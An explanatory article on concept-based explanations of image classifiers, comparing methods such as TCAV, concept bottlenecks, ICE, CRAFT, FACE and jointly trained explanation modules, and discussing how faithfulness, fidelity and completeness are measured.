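# Concept-based explanations and the training of the models they explain

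## What is a concept-based explanation, and how can training tie it to a model?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that people can name or recognise. Older methods highlight the pixels in an image that mattered most. A concept-based method identifies properties such as a bird's red wings in a photograph or a bone spur in a knee X-ray, and connects them to the model's answer. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human defines. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept mathematically as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

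The models are mostly image classifiers, neural networks that assign each input x to one of a fixed set of classes. The backbone layers turn x into an internal representation z, a long list of numbers, and the head turns z into a predicted class ŷ. Each layer's output depends on its weights, which training adjusts. A loss measures how far the prediction is from the true label y. The gradient of the loss shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would change the loss, and training uses it to shift the weights slightly so that the loss falls. The gradient reaches only the weights used to compute the output, and engineers can also freeze part of the network, leaving its weights unchanged.

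An explanation module adds a concept detector, which computes a score ĉ for each concept, usually from z, and another small component that links the scores to the output. In supervised concept learning, people annotate the training images with the true concepts c, and a second loss compares ĉ with c. In unsupervised concept learning, the network learns its own concepts without such annotations. Users then have to work out what each concept stands for, as Sinha and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*.

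Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into four equally common species, A, B, C and D. Only species A and B have red wings. The classifier names the species, and the explanation reports whether the bird has red wings. Even if the report is always correct, two species remain possible, so this is an incomplete concept set, meaning that it lacks something the label depends on.

### Two questions about training

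Writers usually divide explanations into post-hoc and ante-hoc, but they define the terms differently. Kůr and colleagues call an explanation ante-hoc if the concepts take part in the prediction. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, call it ante-hoc if the network learns it during training, and in their own system the prediction bypasses the concepts. The terms are clearer if they refer only to timing, so that a post-hoc explanation is one fitted to a finished model and an ante-hoc explanation is one that develops as the model trains.

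Systems can differ in two separate ways. Training couples two parts of a system if the loss of one changes the weights of the other. The prediction depends on the concepts if it passes through them, so that a different concept score could produce a different answer. Some systems have both properties, some have only one, and some have neither.

| Arrangement | Does the loss of one part change the weights of the other? | Does the prediction pass through the concepts? |
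|---|---|---|
| Concept directions found in a frozen network | No | No |
| Bottleneck built on a frozen backbone, or trained sequentially | No (the class loss sends no gradient into the concepts) | Yes |
| Module trained beside the classifier | Yes | No |
| Jointly trained bottleneck | Yes | Yes |

To find a concept direction in a frozen network, a researcher collects photographs with and without red wings, runs them through the backbone, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of representations. The classifier gives a direction w in the space of z, and the concept score is how far z lies along w. TCAV, a well-known method, then computes whether the output for species A would rise if z moved slightly in that direction, and reports the share of images for which it would. This procedure does not change the bird classifier or its predictions.

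In a concept bottleneck model, the head receives only the concept scores. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, study a version that starts from directions of the kind just described and replaces the old head with a new linear one trained only on the scores. The class loss changes only the new head. The same is true in sequential training, where engineers train the detector on the concept annotations, then freeze it and train the head on its outputs. The head therefore adapts to the detector's errors, but the detector does not adapt to the head. In independent training, the head is trained on the annotated concepts and receives the detector's errors only in use, which tends to reduce accuracy, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025).

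The "no" in that row of the table needs qualifying, because Aysel and colleagues started with a backbone that had already learned to distinguish the 200 bird species in their data. The class labels had therefore shaped z before the search for concepts began, though they were not used to find the concept directions.

Sarkar and colleagues provide the main example of a module beside the classifier. They attach a concept layer to the backbone, while the ordinary head still predicts from z. A second small classifier predicts the class from the concept scores, and an extra loss penalises differences between its predictions and the main head's. This loss sends gradients into the shared backbone, so the finished classifier differs from one trained alone. However, deleting the concept layer after training would not change the main head's predictions.

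In a jointly trained bottleneck both answers are yes. Detector and head train together on the sum

L = L_class(ŷ, y) + λ · L_concept(ĉ, c),

where λ sets how much the concept annotations count. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, spell out the difference from sequential training: there the detector receives only the gradient of the concept loss, here it receives that of the class loss as well, and with a small λ the class loss does most of the shaping. A score labelled "red wings" may then carry information about the species that wing colour does not contain (leakage), and the detector and head may come to fit each other and no other partner (co-adaptation).

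### What the measures measure

The property most people want from an explanation is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They expect no method to be faithful everywhere, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of labeling methods faithful or unfaithful. Because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it, researchers use indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and these can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts faithfulness as an open validation problem.

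Three other quantities are easier to compute. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a prediction made from the explanation matches the model's own prediction. Concept-only accuracy is how often a prediction made from the concept scores alone matches the true label. Concept accuracy is how often the scores agree with the annotated concepts. Sarkar and colleagues report concept-only accuracy as "faithfulness", but this conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, which exclude human-provided labels from any test of faithfulness. Their reason is that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to account for the wrong answer.

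In the bird example, if the classifier and the detector never err, concept accuracy is 100%, but concept-only accuracy and fidelity are both 50%, because any head given only "red wings" has to guess between A and B. Kůr and colleagues define the model completeness error as the smallest average error that any head could achieve in recovering the model's outputs from the concepts. The error of a particular explanation can never be smaller than that. They also prove an upper bound for methods that rebuild z from the concepts and pass it to the original head. The fidelity error of these methods is at most the error in rebuilding z, multiplied by a constant for how sharply the head's output can change with z.

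An explanation can also have high fidelity but mediocre concept-only accuracy. Sarkar and colleagues tested their module on an early edition of the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), with 6,033 photographs of 200 species and 312 annotated attributes. Without concept annotations in training, fidelity was 97.5% but concept-only accuracy was only 61.5%. The classifier itself was right only 63.1% of the time, and an explanation that matches it closely also reproduces its mistakes. When they added the annotations, fidelity fell to 95.9%, but the learned concepts moved closer to the annotated ones, as the distance between them fell from 1.29 to 1.14. The version trained without annotations matched the human concepts less well, despite its higher fidelity, because nothing in unsupervised training ties a given score to a given attribute.

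Aysel and colleagues found a wider gap on the later edition of CUB, which has about 11,800 photographs and 112 binary concepts. Their bottleneck has a linear head, so each concept's contribution to a class is its score times a weight, and the contributions (with a constant) add up to the class score. These contributions describe exactly how the head reaches its answer, although the original network that supplied the backbone may have answered differently. But the concept that contributed most was present in only about 55% of the correctly classified photographs. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". Ranking concepts by score alone gives 85%, but that ranking ignores the weights, so it doesn't show which concepts contributed most. Some of the misses may not be errors, because a concept's absence can be evidence for a class, and the count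 treats such cases as failures.

Concept-only accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction, by staying high when the scores no longer match the concepts they are named after. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained joint bottlenecks on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, with ten concepts such as "red", "circle" and "large". They lowered λ from 1 to 0.1 and 0.01, which reduced the influence of the concept annotations. The models kept near-perfect class accuracy while agreement with the true concepts fell to chance. A bottleneck's head receives only the concept scores, so its class accuracy is a concept-only accuracy, and the scores still held the information needed to predict the classes.

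Fidelity is the measure most often used in place of faithfulness. Inferring one from the other requires an assumption, stated explicitly by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Suppose that every photograph of species A and B shows reeds, and that the classifier uses the reeds to separate A and B from C and D. An explanation based on red wings would then reproduce that separation on every photograph but still be false. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found a related weakness in how fidelity is measured. Checking an explanation requires a surrogate, a rule that computes the model's output from the explanation, and some earlier surrogates were complex enough to include a small neural network. Kumar and Ahuja replaced the concepts with increasingly random ones, which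 should lower the score, and the earlier surrogates failed this check. Part of the measured fidelity can therefore come from the surrogate rather than the explanation.

### Why explain afterwards, and why train together

The case for post-hoc explanation is largely practical. It works on models that already exist and, according to *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024), offers insight into a model without compromising its accuracy. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies mostly use off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and think about explanation later. It also describes an opposing camp, which holds that only a model designed for explanation can be explained faithfully. Madsen and colleagues criticize both approaches, arguing that post-hoc methods have repeatedly looked promising and then been refuted,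 while designs that count as interpretable are often only partly so. In a bottleneck, for example, anyone can read the weights of the linear head, but the detector that feeds it is an ordinary deep network.

Sarkar and colleagues argue for training the explainer and the classifier together because, with a post-hoc explanation, a developer may not know which of them to repair. If red wings are missing from the explanation of a photograph of species A, the concept direction may be poor, or it may be fine and the classifier may be ignoring the wings and relying on the reeds. Training the network to explain as it learns to predict is meant to keep the explanation and the prediction in agreement. In their system the two still disagree on about 2.5% of the CUB photographs without concept annotations and 4% with them, and for those photographs the developer again cannot tell which part is at fault.

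Critics worry about cases where the explanation and the model agree. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined systems in which a selector picks the important pixels of an image and a predictor, trained together with it, classifies the image from those pixels alone. One such system recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel, even though no single pixel identifies a digit. The selector had in effect classified the image itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, which the predictor had learned to decode. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are no more classes than pixels, selecting at most one pixel best satisfies the training objective, which penalises the number of pixels selected. They propose judging the selections with a separate predictor, trained on randomly masked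 images, which has had no chance to learn the selector's code.

Their experiments concern pixels, so they show what joint training can do, but not how often it does so with concepts. The same problem could also arise with the birds. If the loss rewards only agreement with the classifier, a score that is high for A and C does as well as one that is high for A and B, even though the first matches no wing colour. Concept annotations make this less likely. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained joint bottlenecks on CUB with full annotations and λ = 1, the models detected every concept at least as often as chance. That is a low bar, but their weakly supervised models of coloured shapes did little better than chance.

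Kumar and Ahuja go further than most advocates and write that merging explanation and model removes the need to check faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected that view, arguing that a claim of inherent interpretability has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc method. For a bottleneck, Kumar and Ahuja are right about the last step, from scores to class, because the head receives only the scores. But the merger does not ensure that the detector's "red wings" score depends on the wings.

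## How faithful are concept explanations of a classifier that is already trained?

A frozen classifier does not change when it is explained, so it serves as the baseline for joint training. A module that changes the classifier should explain it better than researchers can explain a network trained without explanation in mind.

### From a direction to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method tests whether moving z along a concept's direction would raise a class's output. They call this direction a concept activation vector, v, and for a concept such as "striped" they find it by separating striped pictures from random ones. In one case, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

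Separating the groups shows only that z holds information about stripes. To test whether the rest of the network uses it, TCAV computes the directional derivative

S_k(x) = ∇h_k(z) · v,

where h_k(z) is the score for class k and ∇h_k(z) is its gradient with respect to z. If S_k(x) is 2, a tiny step of length ε along v raises the class score by about 2ε. The TCAV score, the share of class-k images for which S_k(x) is positive, ignores size, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every photograph gets 1.0, while one that raises it strongly in 60% of them gets 0.6.

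Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain each vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a result in which "dotted" had seemed important for zebras.

They also tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was roughly known. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on the picture should stay accurate when the captions are removed. All four networks stayed accurate on cabs, and the TCAV score of the picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's TCAV score. When 50 people looked at pixel heatmaps for two of the networks,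 they identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is good evidence for TCAV, but a picture and a caption are much easier to tell apart than two kinds of plumage.

### Are the concepts enough?

A high TCAV score for each of ten concepts doesn't mean that the ten together account for the prediction. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) make this point in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* with a model that computes an exclusive-or. Suppose a network answers "yes" if a bird has either red wings or a long tail, but not both. More red raises the output for short-tailed birds and lowers it for long-tailed ones, so the TCAV score for red wings may be near 0.5 and fail the significance test, even though the network always uses wing colour.

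Their completeness score measures the whole set of concepts at once:

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance).

A_model is the network's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores alone. To estimate A_concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network g that turns the concept scores back into a representation, which they pass to the original head. If the model is 90% accurate, the concepts give 72% and chance is 10%, then η = (0.72 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.775. In the exclusive-or example, with each feature present half the time, η is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for the two together.

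Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, so η rescales the accuracy of predictions made from the concepts alone and does not measure their fidelity to the model. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 72%, those predictions could match the model's on anywhere from 62% to 82% of the images.

Their method, ConceptSHAP, also searches for a complete set of concepts. It trains the concept vectors and g together while the classifier stays frozen, with an extra term that pulls each concept towards its closest image patches and pushes the concepts apart. It then gives each concept a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average rise in η when that concept is added to the ones before it, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts. On artificial images where 5 of 15 shapes determined the labels, users recognised all 5 from ConceptSHAP's concepts and 3 from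 those of ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments.

On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that was 90% accurate. Yeh and colleagues then added phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 for the two negative concepts and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 for the two positive ones. This is stronger evidence than the completeness score because it comes from the network's response to changed text. However, the concept with the largest effect had an importance (Shapley value) of 0.280, below the 0.306 of the other negative concept. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the other concept catches mildly negative reviews that this one misses. A Shapley value depends on what the other concepts already cover, so it doesn't predict how much a single concept can change the output.

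*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that when people supply the concepts, a low completeness score is a sign that they should label more concepts.

### Rebuilding the representation from concepts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, find concepts by splitting up the representation itself. Their method, ICE, collects the representations of many image patches in a table A, with one row per patch. Many networks set negative values to zero, so A has no negative entries, and ICE looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

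A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. Because these amounts can't be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to produce parts such as a beak or a wing. Multiplying U by Wᵀ approximates the original representation. The original head can classify this approximation, so researchers can measure what the approximation loses.

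*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) extends this in three ways, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). It splits concepts into sub-concepts, estimates their importance from how strongly the output varies with each one, and maps where each concept occurs in the image. In its best-known example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and the two most influential concepts CRAFT found were "dirt" and "ski pants". Fel and colleagues explain that people who shovel snow from a driveway typically wear ski pants. The example alone doesn't establish that this plausible explanation is faithful.

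Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, object that ICE and CRAFT assume a weighted sum of concepts can rebuild the representation. They also object that the factorisation gives different concepts on each run because it starts from random values. They replace the factorisation with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the representation and rebuilds it non-linearly. The autoencoder can capture more than a weighted sum can, but it makes the calculation from concepts to prediction more complicated.

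A good reconstruction can still give the wrong prediction, because the head is more sensitive to some directions in z than to others. A small error along a sensitive direction can change the class, while a large error elsewhere may change nothing. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a second term to the factorisation and minimise

½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(U Wᵀ)).

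The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Its gradient passes through the head but changes only U and W, so training fits the concepts to the classifier's predictions without changing the classifier. In Sarkar and colleagues' module, a loss with a similar purpose also changes the backbone.

On ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-34 network, ICE had the smallest reconstruction error (0.296, against 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE) but the largest divergence (0.359, against 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE). The network had correctly classified every picture in a set of trains. It still classified all of them correctly after FACE's reconstruction, but only 40% after CRAFT's. FACE's improvement was largest on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where its divergence was 0.021, against 0.110 for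 CRAFT.

Bhusal and colleagues cite Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the probabilities can differ for a given divergence. Under that limit, an average divergence of 0.22 still allows about a third of the total probability to move to other classes, and 0.021 allows about a tenth. They also averaged their results over correctly classified images, so the results don't show how well FACE explains the network's mistakes. They ran no study with users, so it is unknown whether the extra term makes the concepts harder to recognise.

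### Why deleting concepts is a weak test

Bhusal and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They removed the concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. A steeper fall gives a higher score and counts as evidence that the model relied on those concepts. On ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that such tests don't measure faithfulness, first because nobody knows how to delete a concept without affecting other evidence. Suppose a researcher paints a bird's red wings grey to remove evidence for species A. If species C has grey wings, the edit also adds evidence for C. Setting a concept score to zero inside the network doesn't solve the problem, because the directions for "red wings" and "red breast" may overlap, in which case removing one also removes part of the other.

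Their second reason is that the altered input may be unlike anything the model has seen. A network can behave erratically on such inputs, so accuracy may fall because the input is strange rather than because the concept is missing. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers deliberately hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature in natural inputs by changing how the model behaved on unnatural ones.

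Exchanging concepts between real images avoids having to set them to an artificial zero. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, did this with a detector of manipulated face images, without changing the detector. They extracted 16 concepts and replaced the concept amounts in one image's representation with those of another image, keeping the rest. The detector then gave the second image's class in 87.34% of cases. The combined representation may still be one that no real image would produce, and with only two classes, "real" and "fake", the answer would often match by chance. Vanian and colleagues also corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding or removing concepts. This shows that changing the concepts can change the answer, but not that the concepts caused the mistakes.

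### Adding up the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, leaves the input alone. It tests whether a reader who has the explanation could work out the model's output. For each class i, the surrogate computes

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k} · s_{i,k},

where s_{i,k} is the score of concept k in the image and α_{i,k} is its stated importance for the class. Kumar and Ahuja keep this rule linear because it stands for the calculation a person has to do, and a complicated rule would only move the puzzle from the model to the surrogate.

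A linear rule can in principle be exact. The classifier's last layer multiplies z by a vector f_i for each class and adds a constant. The multiplication is the same as measuring how far z lies along the direction of f_i and multiplying by the length of f_i. So the last layer already has the form "concept score times importance", with one unnamed concept per class.

SURF uses two measures to compare the surrogate with the model over all classes, not just the predicted one. The first is the mean absolute error in the raw class scores, whose scale differs between networks. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. Kumar and Ahuja use both because converting the scores to probabilities can hide errors in unlikely classes.

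The check with increasingly random explanations used a ResNet-50 network fine-tuned on Caltech-101, an image dataset with 101 kinds of object. The first explanation copied the network's last layer exactly. The second kept the layer's directions but had random importances, and the third was entirely random. The table shows the error in the class probabilities, which should rise from left to right.

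| Surrogate | Exact copy | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's surrogate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate rebuilds z without using the importances, so its results can't show that the importances are wrong. With ConceptSHAP's surrogate, which has about a million trainable weights, the random explanation got a far better result than the exact one. With random importances, SURF's surrogate had a probability error of 0.862 but still picked the same class as the model 97.5% of the time, so measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed the problem.

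SURF has an advantage in this check because the exact copy has the same form as SURF's surrogate, so it must score zero. The set-up may also partly explain the result for ConceptSHAP. Yeh and colleagues gave g all the concept scores together, but here g received the scores of one class at a time, which in this check meant a single number. The failure of ICE's surrogate is harder to dispute, because its formula does not depend on the importances.

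Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods, with five concepts for each class. Besides ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP they tested CDISCO, which uses a different matrix decomposition; MCD, in which a concept is a group of directions and not a single one; HU-MCD, which finds such groups in segments of the image; and a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds z from a few active features out of a large set. The results for Caltech-101 were:

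| Method | Error in class probabilities | Same top class as the model | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Five of the seven methods match the model's top class at least 90% of the time, but even the best misplaces about a fifth of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Results were similar for two other network designs, where the sparse autoencoder had errors of 0.567 and 0.226. In recognising facial attributes, MCD reached 96.6% accuracy and the sparse autoencoder 81.9%, while ConceptSHAP and CDISCO were near 51% and CRAFT was at 19.6%. For a network that estimates people's ages,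 the sparse autoencoder differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO by 32.6.

They give two reasons for the errors. Most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concept scores mean little on other images, but SURF still uses those scores to compute the scores of all 101 classes. Most of the methods also don't try to reproduce the class scores when they look for concepts.

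A third possible reason for ICE's poor result is that its importances come from TCAV, and a TCAV score is a share of images, not an amount by which to multiply a concept. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja used weights that give each concept's actual contribution to the class score. ICE's result therefore shows that readers can't add up its concepts to get the output, but the concepts may still be the ones the model uses. Not being able to add them up is still a defect, because readers see the importances and will probably treat them as weights.

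As the number of concepts increased, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only marginally or got worse on at least one measure. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test. The comparison of seven methods did not include FACE. FACE's divergence term addresses the second of Kumar and Ahuja's reasons, but FACE still learns each class's concepts separately. Its good results come from reconstruction and deletion, not from adding up the explanation.

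SURF applies only to the last layer, where the rest of the calculation is linear. It doesn't test how the network computes z or whether people understand the concepts.

### What no later explainer can change

Making an explanation easier to understand usually makes it less exact. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained classifiers of indoor and outdoor scenes with 16 concepts such as "bed", and measured the average distance between the explanation's output and the model's. When concepts could take any numerical value, the distance was 0.93 for a two-class model and 1.26 for a 16-class model. When human annotations marked each concept as simply present or absent, the distances were 4.20 and 2.95. The trend has an exception, since in the two-class model concepts expressed as probabilities gave a larger distance (6.79) than yes-or-no concepts.

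Some of this loss comes from the format, because a yes or no carries less information than a number. But some of it may come from the network. Suppose the bird classifier separates species A from B by a mixture of feather texture, lighting and background that no one has a word for. An explainer can either leave the mixture out and predict the output badly, or include it as a direction that nobody can interpret. To account for the full class score, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD take the second option and add a remainder that they can't show to users as a concept. Yeh and colleagues similarly suggest that when concepts have a high completeness score but are incoherent, the network may be basing its decisions on something hard to explain.

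The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because a large error may equally come from a poor method. The spread from 0.195 to 0.932 on the same network shows how much the choice of method matters, and better methods may reduce the error further. But if the features don't divide into parts that people can name, a better method will only describe that lack of nameable parts more accurately. An engineer could replace the head with one that uses only named concepts, but the result would be a different classifier.

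Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the scores showed that the model gave weight to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. TCAV had helped to locate the fault, but it cannot change a frozen network to correct it. Yeh and colleagues suggest, as future work, training the network and its concepts together so that the features themselves can change.

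## What happens when an explanation module is trained beside the classifier?

If a frozen network's features don't divide into parts that people can name, engineers can try to change the features. Sarkar and colleagues attach an explanation module before training starts and train it together with the classifier. They expect the classifier to lose little accuracy because its prediction doesn't pass through the concepts.

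### One representation, two heads

In the main experiments, a ResNet-18 backbone turns a photograph into a representation, z. The main head computes the class from z, as in an ordinary classifier. The concept detector, a single layer of weights, turns the same z into a short list of concept scores. A second head, also a single layer, predicts the class from those scores alone, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the photograph from them.

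The number of concepts depends on the dataset. There are 10 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of 10 kinds of object), 100 for ImageNet (1,000 kinds), 85 for AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) and 312 for CUB. For AwA2 and CUB, the number of concepts equals the number of annotated attributes.

The system trains on the sum

L = L_class + α · L_reconstruction + β · L_fidelity + μ · L_concept.

L_class compares the main head's prediction with the true label. L_reconstruction is the squared difference between the photograph and the decoder's copy of it, and L_fidelity measures how far apart the two heads' predictions are. L_concept compares the scores with human annotations and is omitted where there are none. The paper's *Supplementary* gives the weights as 0.0001 for L_reconstruction, 0.1 for L_fidelity and 1 for L_concept.

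The gradient of each term reaches different parts of the system:

| Loss term | Main head | Backbone | Concept detector | Concept head | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reconstruction | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fidelity | Yes, unless stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concept annotations | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four terms change the backbone, so the explanation module shapes the classifier through z.

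The decoder is meant to make the concept scores retain information about the image. When Sarkar and colleagues removed it on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly, but the images that scored highest for a given concept no longer had anything obvious in common. The decoder isn't needed for prediction or explanation after training, so engineers can delete it then.

For data without annotations, the system can train on an extra task. It rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the rotation from the concept scores. On CUB this raised concept-only accuracy from 61.49% to 61.81%, but the main head's accuracy fell from 63.05% to 61.93%.

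### Which head moves towards the other?

Suppose a photograph shows bird species A, and "red wings" is the only concept. The main head can use everything in z and gives species A a probability of 0.9. The concept head can't separate A from species B, which also has red wings, so it gives A a probability of 0.5.

*Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian, 2024) builds on this framework and describes its fidelity loss as a mean squared error. If the main head scores species A at 0.9 and the concept head scores it at 0.5, the squared error is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. Its derivative is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 with respect to the main head's score and −0.8 with respect to the concept head's. A training step that moved each score against its derivative by a tenth of the derivative's size would lower the main head's score to 0.82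 and raise the concept head's to 0.58, so the classifier and its explainer would move equally far towards each other.

A programmer can prevent this by stopping the gradient at the main head's score, which makes the score a fixed target. The 0.9 then stays fixed and only the 0.5 moves. Neither the paper by Sarkar and colleagues nor the *Supplementary* mentions such a stop, but there may have been one, since it takes only a line of code and papers often omit such details. Even with this stop, the fidelity loss would still reach the backbone through the concept detector. To isolate the classifier completely, the programmer would also need a second stop between z and the detector, and would have to keep the reconstruction and annotation losses out of the backbone.

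With a fidelity weight of 0.1, the downward push on the main head's score is 0.08. The classification loss, −ln(0.9), pushes the same score up with a strength of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which is about 14 times as strong. If the fidelity loss compares probabilities, as in this example, the main head would still become more confident about species A, but a little more slowly.

The pull can be much stronger in other systems. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) proposes a similar arrangement called FLINT. Its explanation module passes the outputs of one or two later layers of the backbone through a small network of about three layers, which produces 24 to 36 concept scores in the main experiments. A linear head predicts the class from these scores. FLINT also has a decoder, and another loss that favours few active concepts per image but a wide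 variety across images. It uses no concept annotations.

FLINT's fidelity loss is a cross-entropy,

L_fidelity = −Σ_k q_k · log p_k,

where p_k is the main head's probability for class k and q_k is the concept head's. In ordinary training, the true label stands in the place of q and the loss pulls p towards it. Here the concept head's prediction stands in that place, so the formula pulls the classifier towards the explainer. It also pushes the concept head towards the class that the main head considers most likely.

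Adding this to the classification loss gives a simple result. For a fixed q, the best value of p for the true class is

p = (1 + βq) / (1 + β).

For CIFAR-10, Parekh and colleagues set β to 0.6. If the concept head's output stayed at 0.5 for species A, the main head's would settle at 1.3/1.6, or about 0.81, instead of approaching 1. In real training the concept head's output also changes, so the effect should be smaller. But they state that they backpropagate the interpretation loss into the classifier.

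They also trained the same network without the module to check whether the module harms the classifier. Accuracy with and without the module was 84.5% and 84.7% on CIFAR-10, 85.7% and 85.3% on QuickDraw (a set of sketches), and 71.0% and 71.3% on CUB. So the module barely changes accuracy, but accuracy depends only on the top class and would not change if confidence in that class fell from 0.95 to 0.81.

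Such a shift isn't always bad. If the classifier stops using some mixture of lighting and background that nobody can name, fidelity rises and the explanation becomes a better account of the classifier. But fidelity also rises if the classifier stops using a real difference between species A and B, even though that makes it a worse classifier.

### What the two heads achieved

Sarkar and colleagues compared their system with the concept bottleneck and SENN, two designs whose predictions pass through the concepts. SENN is a self-explaining network that adds up learned concepts using weights it computes for each image. All figures are percentages, and the two middle columns show the accuracy of the new system's two heads.

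| Data | SENN | Bottleneck | Main head | Concept head | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no annotations | 84.50 | – | 91.68 | 90.86 | 99.11 |
| ImageNet, no annotations | 58.55 | – | 65.09 | 59.73 | 90.22 |
| AwA2, no annotations | 76.41 | – | 81.04 | 79.29 | 97.84 |
| AwA2, with annotations | – | 81.61 | 85.70 | 83.30 | 97.19 |
| CUB, no annotations | 58.81 | – | 63.05 | 61.49 | 97.52 |
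| CUB, with annotations | – | 64.17 | 65.28 | 62.59 | 95.87 |

The concept head is the fairer comparison with SENN and the bottleneck, because all three have to predict from concepts. The main head, which doesn't, beats the rival design in every row. On CIFAR-10 the concept head is more than six points ahead of SENN. On ImageNet it leads by only 1.2 points, and another table in the same paper gives its accuracy as 58.73%, which would reduce the lead to 0.2. With annotations, it beats the bottleneck on AwA2 but loses to it on CUB, by 62.59% to 64.17%. The paper nevertheless claims that its method consistently outperforms the baselines on its measures of explanation. It reports no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

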